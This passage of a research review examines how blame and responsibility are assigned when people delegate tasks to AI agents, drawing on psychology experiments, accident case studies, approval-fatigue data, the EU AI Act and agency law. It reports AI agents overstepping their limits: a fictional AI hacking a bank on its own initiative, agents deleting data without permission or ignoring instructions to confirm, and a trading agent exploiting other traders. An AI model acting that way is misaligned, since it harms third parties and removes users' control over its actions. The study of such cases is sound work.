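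Travel and communication are roughly what Heyneman delegated, and communication also covers the emails that troubled the students. The students may have reacted differently from the survey respondents because they had just watched an agent send a message to a professor, while the survey described tasks in general terms. People can easily like the idea of an agent that handles their correspondence, then like it less when they think about a particular message.

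Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep control of important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to ask before confirming it. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because when people described how they would like the AI to work, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what it did. The question didn't ask about approval, so others may have taken it for granted. That is dangerous with an agent, because it may treat an instruction that doesn't mention approval as permission to go ahead.

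### Whether it feels like your own doing

If you flick a switch and a light comes on, you feel that you turned it on. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and they often measure it by asking people to estimate the short interval between an action and its result. People tend to underestimate that interval when the action was voluntary.

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used this method to study people who give a computer an order. In the second of their two online experiments, 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds, players pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke that direction aloud, and the ghost moved. In others, players pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

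Players perceived the gap between pressing the key and hearing the computer as shorter than it was, which suggests that they felt they had made it speak. They didn't do this for the gap between the computer's voice and the ghost's movement, even when they had chosen the direction themselves. But when the researchers asked them directly how far they had caused the movement, players who had picked the direction mostly said that they had caused it, and players who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they hadn't.

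So people can judge that they caused something without having the immediate feeling of doing it. This can also happen when no machine is involved. Didion and colleagues were following up an experiment in which one person's action prompted another person to act, and neither seemed to feel agency over the final result.

We should be careful about applying this to AI agents. The space bar left the direction to chance, whereas Heyneman's agent was trying to get him what he wanted. The second interval also began with the computer's voice rather than the player's own action, so the test may have missed a feeling of causing the whole sequence. Even so, the players' judgements fit well with the results for the dial. If people feel less like the cause of something when their instruction is less specific, a vague instruction may make them feel less bad about cheating. No experiment has yet tested both.

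Someone who gave an agent an open goal may therefore say sincerely, but wrongly, that the result had nothing to do with him. He feels this way partly because of how he gave the instruction, but his responsibility depends on what he could have foreseen and prevented. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers get people to reflect on their part in what a system does, because designers can't rely on people to feel it.

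People may also feel that good results aren't really theirs. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people felt less ownership of text they published when an AI had written it for them, and young professionals said using ChatGPT made their work feel less like an accomplishment. In the survey itself, people who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it, but trust in the agent mattered much more.

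A highly personalised agent might have the opposite effect. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her decisions. Its trades are so like her own that she approves them all and doesn't notice when it starts taking advantage of less informed traders. In the paper's explanation, she overlooks the harm because she identifies with the agent, whereas Köbis and colleagues think people cheat because a machine puts some distance between them and the act. Each explanation could be true of different users. The paper's predictions are untested, and the die-roll experiments can't confirm or refute them because the programs had no information about the people they were reporting for.

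## Whom observers blame for means the system chose

A user may feel that she had little to do with what her agent did, but observers may disagree. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people judge such cases, all built on one invented story. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a powerful AI system to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about crime. The system considers its options, decides that hacking is the best one, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing millions of dollars in losses.

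The story is more plausible than it sounds. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems.

In the first experiment, 50 people rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how foreseeable the outcome was to each. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each of them. The scales were separate, so a participant could blame both heavily or neither. On average, they gave the AI 78.4 for blame and Brown 45.0, and the ratings for causing the losses were similar. Of the explanations participants gave for their answers, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% breaking a norm.

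These figures don't explain why participants blamed the AI more. The AI chose to hack, but it also carried out the hacking, and people tend to see whoever acts last before a harm as the main cause.

### Who thought of hacking the bank

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. About 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the second, he only asks for money, as before. In the third, he gives no instruction but mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would bring influence and hacks the bank.

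| Version of the story | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown chooses the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown chooses the goal and the AI chooses the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI breaks into the same bank in every version, but most of the blame moved from Brown to the AI when the hacking became the AI's idea. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. That makes sense if people care about who chose the means, because the AI had already chosen them. If people blamed whoever was closest to the harm, they would have blamed the AI most in every version, and if they blamed whoever started things off, they would have blamed Brown most whenever he gave the instruction.

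But the story doesn't separate choosing the means from intending something wrong. When Brown names the means, he is asking for a crime, and that version also calls him "a malicious user", so participants may have blamed him for his bad intentions. Suppose he had instead told the AI to raise the money by selling concert tickets through a particular website, which then leaked the buyers' card details. He would have chosen the means without intending harm. If people blamed him more for the leak than when the AI picked the website, that would show that choosing the means increases blame even without bad intentions.

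In the last version, Brown only talked about his plans, yet he got as much blame as when he asked for the money. It is also hard to see what he did wrong there. Participants may have thought he was hinting, or some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure. Each version had only 50 to 60 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

### When the AI gives the orders

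The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and Brown, working alone, does the hacking. In one version the AI tells him to hack the bank, while in the other it tells him only to make money and hacking is his own idea. About 160 new participants read these stories. These two versions and two from the second experiment cover every combination of who thinks of the hacking and who does it.

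| Who thought of the hacking | Who did it | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Brown | 93.9 | 25.9 |
| Brown | The AI | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The AI | Brown | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| The AI | The AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |

Participants blamed the AI more than Brown only when the AI both thought of the crime and committed it. When each did one of these things, participants blamed Brown more, even if the hacking was the AI's idea, so people don't only consider who chose the means. Either the idea or the deed was enough to bring Brown's blame close to 90. The AI's blame was roughly 50 for either one, and more than 70 only when it was responsible for both.

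Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a person. If an AI tells a man to rob a bank, he can refuse, so if he goes ahead, we assume he has made the plan his own. Participants may have thought an AI given the same order has less choice. This explanation is plausible, but Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants how much control they thought either party had. People who have often seen AI systems refuse requests might judge an obedient one more harshly.

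An earlier study in which both agents were human supports this explanation. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, told 90 people in the UK a story in which Adam instructs a hired attacker, Ben, to injure a woman, and she dies. Participants rated Ben's blame at 91.0 out of 100 and Adam's at 83.4. By contrast, an AI that carried out Brown's order got almost 40 points less blame than Brown.

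In another of their experiments, some participants read that Adam had asked Ben only to "rough up" the victim. Adam's blame rating was still 85.2, compared with 91.9 when he wanted her dead. Asking for less harm did little to excuse him, because what he asked for was already wrong. Brown, whose request for money was innocent, got much less blame. If people judge AI users in the same way, someone who hints that her agent should bend the rules can expect to be blamed heavily if it breaks them.

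### Adding a developer

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hacking, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and Brown had left it running while he went grocery shopping.

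When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 87.5, the developer's at 77.8 and the AI's at 49.2. When the AI chose it, they rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI's at 68.5 and Brown's at 36.4. The developer therefore got about as much blame for failing to test the system properly as for ignoring what its tests had found. But participants thought the developer could foresee more when it had seen the test results (80.8) than when it hadn't tested properly (61.7). They seem to have thought that a company can be to blame for a danger it doesn't know about if it should have checked.

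Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer to the story reduced the blame on Brown but not on the AI. Brown's rating was 36.4, down from 49.7 in the second experiment. This is surprising because the new story also gave him a fault, since he had gone out when the developer expected users to supervise the system. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the second experiment's story included Brown's plans for a political campaign and this one didn't. The first experiment's story didn't mention a campaign either, and participants there gave him 45.0. With groups of this size, a drop from 45.0 to 36.4 could easily be chance.

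People also blame the company when they haven't been told about poor testing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants considered ways chatbots can manipulate their users. When a chatbot presented itself as an authority, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When nobody could follow the chatbot's reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. People may be readier to blame the model when the fault seems to lie in its workings.

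### Splitting the AI in two

In the fifth experiment, participants learned that the AI had two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. Splitting the AI this way made little difference when Brown ordered the hacking. But when the hacking was the AI's idea, the blame on Brown was 28.2, down from 49.7 when the AI was a single system. The language model got 69.9 and the tool got 79.3. The drop in Brown's blame is unlikely to be due to chance, even when measured from the 45.0 in the first experiment.

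Brown acted the same way in this version, but participants read a more detailed description of the machine. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over the parts of the system and so assigned less to Brown, although the separate scales didn't require this. If that is right, a company could make its customers look less blameworthy just by describing its agent as a planner connected to a payment tool. The experiment didn't test whether the company would look less blameworthy too, because the story didn't mention a developer.

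The result also fits poorly with the idea that people mainly blame whoever chose the means. The language model worked out that the tool should hack the accounts, yet participants blamed the tool more. Perhaps they cared more about which part did the hacking. But the story described the tool as acting "autonomously", which could have made it seem to be deciding for itself.

All five experiments concern a single crime, and all the participants lived in the UK or the US. The story also tells readers exactly who decided what, which is often disputed in real cases. If people judged Heyneman as they judged Brown, they would blame his agent and its developer more than him. But buying a sponsorship isn't a crime, and much of the cost fell on Heyneman himself, so people might be less interested in punishing anyone and more inclined to tell him he should have been careful.

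### Cars, robots and therapists

Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed Brown more than an AI in the same role. Experiments in other settings have given mixed results. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, even though some of the situations were harder for the vehicle and others for the human. But in a study by Edmond Awad and others that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. This may be because people find it easier to excuse a machine when there is a human driver to blame.

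People don't consistently blame robots more or less than humans either. Carro and Lagnado describe an experiment in which people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. They also describe one set on a farm, in which a robot got less blame than a human or a corporation for the same decision. That difference may have been small, since Nguyen and colleagues describe the farm results as relatively similar for all three.

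In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a bad outcome involving either a human or an AI therapist. Participants blamed the two therapists to a fairly similar degree. But they blamed a human therapist who showed little empathy more than the therapist's supervisor, while they blamed an AI therapist and its supervisor about equally. So even when people blame an AI about as much as a human, they may expect more of the AI's supervisor than of the human's.

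Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. This agrees with the second bank experiment, where blame shifted to whoever had come up with the crime. It is harder to reconcile with the third, in which Brown got at least 20 points more blame than the AI for doing the same thing. Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less, which might help explain why Brown got less blame once there were two machines to blame.

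Most of these studies compare a human and a machine that make the same mistake. They provide some evidence about whether people hold machines to human standards, but little about how people judge someone who set a goal and left the means to a machine.

### When a human could have stepped in

Two other experiments are closer to delegation, because they vary what a human leaves to the system. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 young adults read about a legal decision that turned out badly. The AI either searched documents for a human reviewer, drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change, or did most of the analysis and left the reviewer to check for obvious procedural errors. As the AI did more, the reviewer's responsibility, rated from 1 to 7, fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

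Liu and Li work in China and recruited all their participants in one city, so people outside the UK and the US seem to reason in a broadly similar way. But each version changed what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and the chance to step in, so we can't tell which of these mattered to the participants.

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous conference abstract from 2026, keeps the system's decision the same and varies only the oversight. A hospital's AI wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, with 260 people, a nurse either had to approve the AI's decisions, could step in if necessary, or had no part in them. Participants held the AI about equally responsible in all three cases. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital's board changed only when the system ran without human oversight.

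This result gives some support to the idea that people care who chose the step. The AI misjudged the patient in every version, and people rated it the same however much power the nurse had to stop it. The result also suggests that people may judge the human much the same whether she must approve every action or can step in when she thinks it necessary.

### Sharing out the fault

In most of these studies, participants could blame each party as much as they liked. Nguyen and colleagues instead asked 199 Americans to divide 100% of the fault in each of two cases between the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI and the AI itself. They first taught participants a simplified version of the legal idea of fault, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether it was foreseeable.

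One of the study's four cases is very close to the problem of subgoals. A man asks an AI agent to fix his restaurant's slow website, without mentioning that he shares the server with his neighbour's electronics shop. The agent finds that the server is full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes those orders without asking. Most of the data belongs to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

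Only 37.1% of the answers in this case gave the AI any of the fault, even though the AI itself chose to delete the data. One participant gave it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants had more people to blame than the readers of the bank story did, including the neighbour, who had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. They had also just learned a legal test. So the AI's high ratings in the bank experiments may depend a good deal on what the researchers asked.

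Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Across all four cases, 97 answers had originally given the AI some of the fault. In 73% of those answers, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Participants may have done much of this by raising everyone else's share in proportion. But in 27% of the answers where the researchers could check this, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

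For example, two participants who judged another case each first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. The other also removed the AI's share, but cut the company's to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. So some people who say they blame the AI don't just mean the company behind it.

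### What a blame rating is evidence of

Someone who rates an AI's blame at 74 out of 100 doesn't necessarily think it deserves resentment. *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023) reports on a study in which people held AI driving assistants responsible while still seeing them mainly as tools. We might similarly blame a boiler for a flood, meaning only that the boiler is what failed. Researchers could learn more by asking participants whether it would make sense for the AI to apologise, or whether anyone else should apologise for it.

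Even if participants do mean moral blame, they may be wrong about who deserves it. Brown makes the same request with the same knowledge whether or not a reader learns that the AI has two parts. His responsibility can't depend on what the reader knows about the software, so if 45.0 is the right amount of blame for him, 28.2 is too low. *Rethinking personhood and agency* likewise separates what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute to them.

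The ratings also can't settle whether responsibility gaps exist. Carro and Lagnado say their results count against such gaps, because participants still held humans causally responsible when the AI acted autonomously. But people who believe in the gap can accept that we will blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

Blame ratings are better evidence about what seems obvious to people. Participants blamed Brown far less for asking for money than for asking the AI to hack a bank. That counts against defending the instrument view by saying it is common sense that whatever a tool does is its user's decision. Participants still blamed someone when the hacking was the AI's idea, rating the developer's blame above 80 for failing to test the system properly.

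People's intuitions about blame also matter to anyone who makes rules about AI. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people are less likely to accept and obey rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary or unfair. If a law made Brown repay everything the bank lost, many of these participants would probably think it too harsh. Legislators might still have good reasons for such a law, for instance if it made users supervise their agents more carefully, but they would have to explain those reasons to people who think Brown only asked for money.

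## How blame falls on the nearest human

People who read about Henry Brown knew who had thought of hacking the bank. After a real accident the public often has to guess, and the easiest person to blame is whoever was at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, even if nobody planned it that way, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

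### What the operators could control

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and let the cooling water drain out. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators then made things worse by switching off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing.

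The operators controlled the pumps but had little control over the information they received. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Nothing in the control room showed that the other valves were closed. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Even so, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

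The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more control. In 2009, as the plane flew from Brazil to France, ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot handed over to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and Elish accepts that these pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do it. But the nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped announcing the stall. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Two pilots also moved their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this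 model because of icing and had not yet replaced them on this plane.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, could have braked if she had been watching the road, and investigators asked whether she had been streaming a television programme. But Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and running it disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber.

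Elish objects that these people took more blame than their share of control justified, while designers, managers and regulators took less. She doesn't claim that the people blamed did nothing wrong. She draws on a few famous accidents and their news coverage, which show that blame is sometimes misplaced this way but not how often.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while indicating that it hadn't, so the technician might give another dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more exposed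 to blame when news breaks quickly and when they could see that something was wrong, even if they couldn't fix it.

### The wrong person, rather than no one

In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves the blame. Elish worries instead that people will blame the wrong person, or blame one person for what several people did.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe keeping a human "in the loop" as one practical answer to responsibility gaps. There is then always someone to name as responsible after an accident, but if that person can't really control the system, her presence only hides the gap. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should take this into account to avoid making scapegoats.

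The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. When the AI hacked the bank on its own initiative, readers blamed it more than they blamed Brown. But Brown hadn't approved the hacking. If he had clicked "allow" on a request he didn't understand, the AI's maker could say he had authorised it, and many people would probably agree.

### Eighty requests in an hour

Suppose the office manager of a dental clinic asks an agent at four o'clock to tidy up the patient records by five. The agent asks her permission before each action, eighty times in all. The first few dozen requests are to merge duplicate entries or correct postcodes. The sixty-third is to run a script called "cleanup". She approves it, and the script deletes the records of every patient who hasn't visited for two years.

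The logged click on "approve" doesn't show that she decided to delete the patients. To decide that, she would have needed enough time to consider the request. If she needs two minutes to check a request properly, the 45 seconds the agent left her for each one wasn't enough.

She would also have needed to understand what she was approving, and she could learn very little from the name of a script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

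Approval also means more if there is a real alternative. If the office manager can only approve the script or abandon the whole job, clicking "approve" may show only that she wants the job finished. If she can also ask for a list of the patients, or tell the agent to archive their records instead, her choice is much better evidence of whether she wants the records deleted.

Finally, the office manager's refusal has to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how an agent deleted Summer Yue's email even though she had told it to "confirm before acting", and didn't stop when she told it to. People can also take away the office manager's power to refuse. She can't freely use the "deny" button if the clinic's owner gets angry whenever she holds up the work.

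Someone who approves a step without time to consider it, an understanding of it, an alternative or the power to refuse has hardly made a decision about the step itself. At most, the office manager decided to let the agent carry on.

### How carefully people check

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

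Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at it. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people who stood to lose their own files might be more careful. But the number of requests plausibly made the testers less careful, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

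In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. People may reject plans more often simply because plans contain more to disagree with, but plans also make it easier to see what the agent is trying to do. If the office manager had read "delete inactive patients" in a plan, she could have judged that subgoal, but "run cleanup" described only the next step. Someone who reads and approves a plan has therefore endorsed its subgoals much more fully than someone who approves the same steps one by one without knowing what they are for.

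Yan had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the requests to overstep. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each, and reported feeling in control.

These participants judged requests selectively. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have been glad of the extra help, so we can't treat every approval as a mistake. Another group could set rules in advance, telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the requests to overstep that they received. They saw fewer requests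 than the first group, so reducing interruptions isn't always enough to make people more careful.

Professional developers aren't consistently careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

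Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. These are self-reports from volunteers and can't show causation. More encouragingly, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without close review.

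### Lawyers who could have looked it up

The nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented. As Yao recounts, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting the fake opinions and continuing to defend them after others questioned whether the opinions existed.

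Yao sees this as the reverse of what happened to Heyneman, because ChatGPT supplied the legal cases and the lawyers used them. That made the lawyers the last people who could have stopped the error. Automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system produces, may have made the cases look sound, but ordinary source-checking was enough to expose them.

The lawyers were in a far better position than the office manager. They could look up each opinion and had the training to understand it. They could leave out any opinion that didn't exist, because nothing reached the court until they filed it. Checking was also their professional duty, and the court relied on them to do it. They got a second chance to check when others questioned the cases, and automation bias is a much weaker excuse for failing to use it.

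### Telling a scapegoat from a careless reviewer

The contrast between the lawyers and the office manager suggests a criterion. A reviewer is negligent if:

1. checking this kind of step was her job, or she had taken it on;
2. a careful person with her time, information and training would have noticed the problem;
3. refusing would have prevented or reduced the harm, at a cost she could reasonably bear;
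4. she didn't take that much care.

She is a scapegoat to the extent that people blame her for more than this.

Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, but that alone doesn't excuse them, just as speeding is still careless if most drivers do it. But if even people who are trying to be careful keep missing dangerous commands after fifty requests, we should blame whoever decided to send them so many requests.

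Responsibility also depends on who set the pace. If the clinic's owner insisted on finishing by five and gave the office manager no better way to check, he bears most of the responsibility. A freelance developer who runs five agents at once and approves whatever they ask has no more time per request than she does, but he created the problem himself, like the driver who sets off exhausted.

The lawyers in *Mata* were negligent by this criterion. The operators at Three Mile Island mostly weren't, because their instruments misled them, although some may have made mistakes that a more careful person would have avoided. The Air France pilots are a harder case. They should have known how to recover from a stall, but the warnings encouraged them to do the opposite, and two of them had gotten little practice on the job at flying without automation.

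The Uber case shows that a person can be both negligent and a scapegoat. If the driver was watching television, a careful person would have done better, and she deserves some blame. But Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, since it is hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the driving. She becomes a scapegoat if people treat her blame as a reason to stop asking about Uber's role.

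The office manager is mostly a scapegoat too. But we would be right to blame her if the third request of the afternoon had included the words "permanently delete 412 patients" and she had approved it without reading it.

### When nobody can stand behind the approval

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that responsibility can fail to arise even when a person signs off on every decision. They have in mind companies where agents write software, automated tests check it and a human approves it. The human has authority, meaning the formal right to make the decision. But she may lack capacity, meaning the ability to understand the decision well enough, in the time available, to take responsibility for it. A decision D falls into a "responsibility vacuum" when it takes effect and no one has both:

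Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In the clinic, 80 decisions per hour needed approval, and a person could properly check 30. A reviewer can understand what she approves when she has no more decisions than she can properly check. As the number grows, she has less time for each one, and beyond some threshold she stops checking and relies on signs such as a green tick from the tests. Better tools and training can raise the threshold, but a company can always add more agents and cross it again. Romanchuk and Bondar think extra automated tests may even make things worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code.

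Romanchuk and Bondar support this with reasoning and schematic examples, not measurements, though it fits what Anthropic's testers did after fifty requests. Even if nobody could take responsibility for a particular approval, somebody decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to hire, and may have had plenty of time to think about it. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves propose making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system. Their argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that companies ask for approval at the wrong point than for the claim that no one is responsible.

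Kropp and Renner (2026) take a more radical view in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*. Writing about healthcare, they argue that responsibility arises from the whole arrangement in which people and machines work, and that we can't attribute it to any of them separately. They are right that people need freedom and resources to act responsibly. The therapists in their main example depend on sensor data that they only partly understand and have little control over. But if we can't attribute responsibility to anyone in particular, it is hard to say why blaming the office manager is any worse than blaming the owner who set her deadline.

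### What European law asks of the overseer

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, but it doesn't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems listed in the Act's first annex.

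The article covers most of what an approval needs to count as a decision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

But Article 14 doesn't mention how much time an overseer should have or how many decisions she can be asked to review. A court could reasonably hold that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at eighty decisions an hour. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) notes that institutions using high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and "support" might include enough time. It would be better if the law required enough time explicitly.

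Article 14 of the AI Act does say that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming the problem. Awareness may not be enough, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about the dangers approved more actions without close review. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that human oversight is necessary, but argues more broadly that the Act's conception of it rests on doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and what they are in a position to know. Fink, who wrote a commentary on Article 14, warns that having a human in the loop is no excuse for weakening other safeguards, and Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports her view that a human shouldn't be the only safeguard against a disastrous decision.

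Many uses of AI agents will fall outside Article 14. Finding someone a place at a conference isn't a high-risk use like recruitment or credit scoring, so the article would probably not have helped Heyneman. It more clearly covers Walton's recruiter, who ranks job applicants with AI. From December 2027, her system will have to let her understand and overrule its rankings. But if her firm expects her to approve four hundred of them in a morning, she may still take the blame for one she had no time to question.

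## How the law treats means an agent selects

A firm can follow Article 14 and still end up in court because its AI system chose a harmful means, and a judge then has to decide who pays. Judges have long decided similar questions about human agents. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Agents are useful largely because they work out steps that their principals haven't thought of.

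### Selling a car, painting a house and leaving the route

Suppose a woman asks a friend to sell her car. He has implied authority to advertise it, even though she didn't mention advertising, but he has no authority to swap it for a motorbike. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, an agent has authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. So a step must serve the woman's goal, and the friend must also have good reason to think she would want him to take it.

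She may have to honour a deal that her friend had no authority to make. If she told a buyer that her friend was handling everything, the buyer can usually hold her to the price her friend agreed, even if she had privately told him to ask for more. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She can also ratify the swap afterwards, for example by keeping the motorbike after she finds out what he did.

These rules mainly determine which agreements bind the principal. When someone is hurt, courts usually look at how much control the principal had over the work. A decorator who is hired to paint the front of a homeowner's house and chooses his own methods is an independent contractor. If his ladder falls on a passer-by, the passer-by can generally sue him but not the homeowner. If he instead works for a company that directs how he does the job, he is its employee, and the company has to pay for harm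 his carelessness causes, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

An employer is liable for only some of the harm its employees cause. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way for a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer will probably be liable if he knocks over a cyclist. If he drives to the coast to see his girlfriend, he is on what lawyers call a frolic, and his employer usually isn't liable. An employee who does the job badly, or even against orders, isn't on a frolic for that reason. When a nightclub bouncer throws a customer out far too roughly, a court may well find that he was still doing his job, because he was trying to serve the club.

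None of these rules requires the principal to have intended the step. They apply even if the woman never thought about advertisements and the nightclub didn't want anyone hurt.

### Yao's proposal

Yao wants courts to extend these rules to AI agents without treating them as legal persons. Yao argues that the ways people work with AI resemble the ways they work with contractors, consultants and employees. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaboration and autonomous drift, and divides collaboration by whether the human or the AI system carries out the plan.

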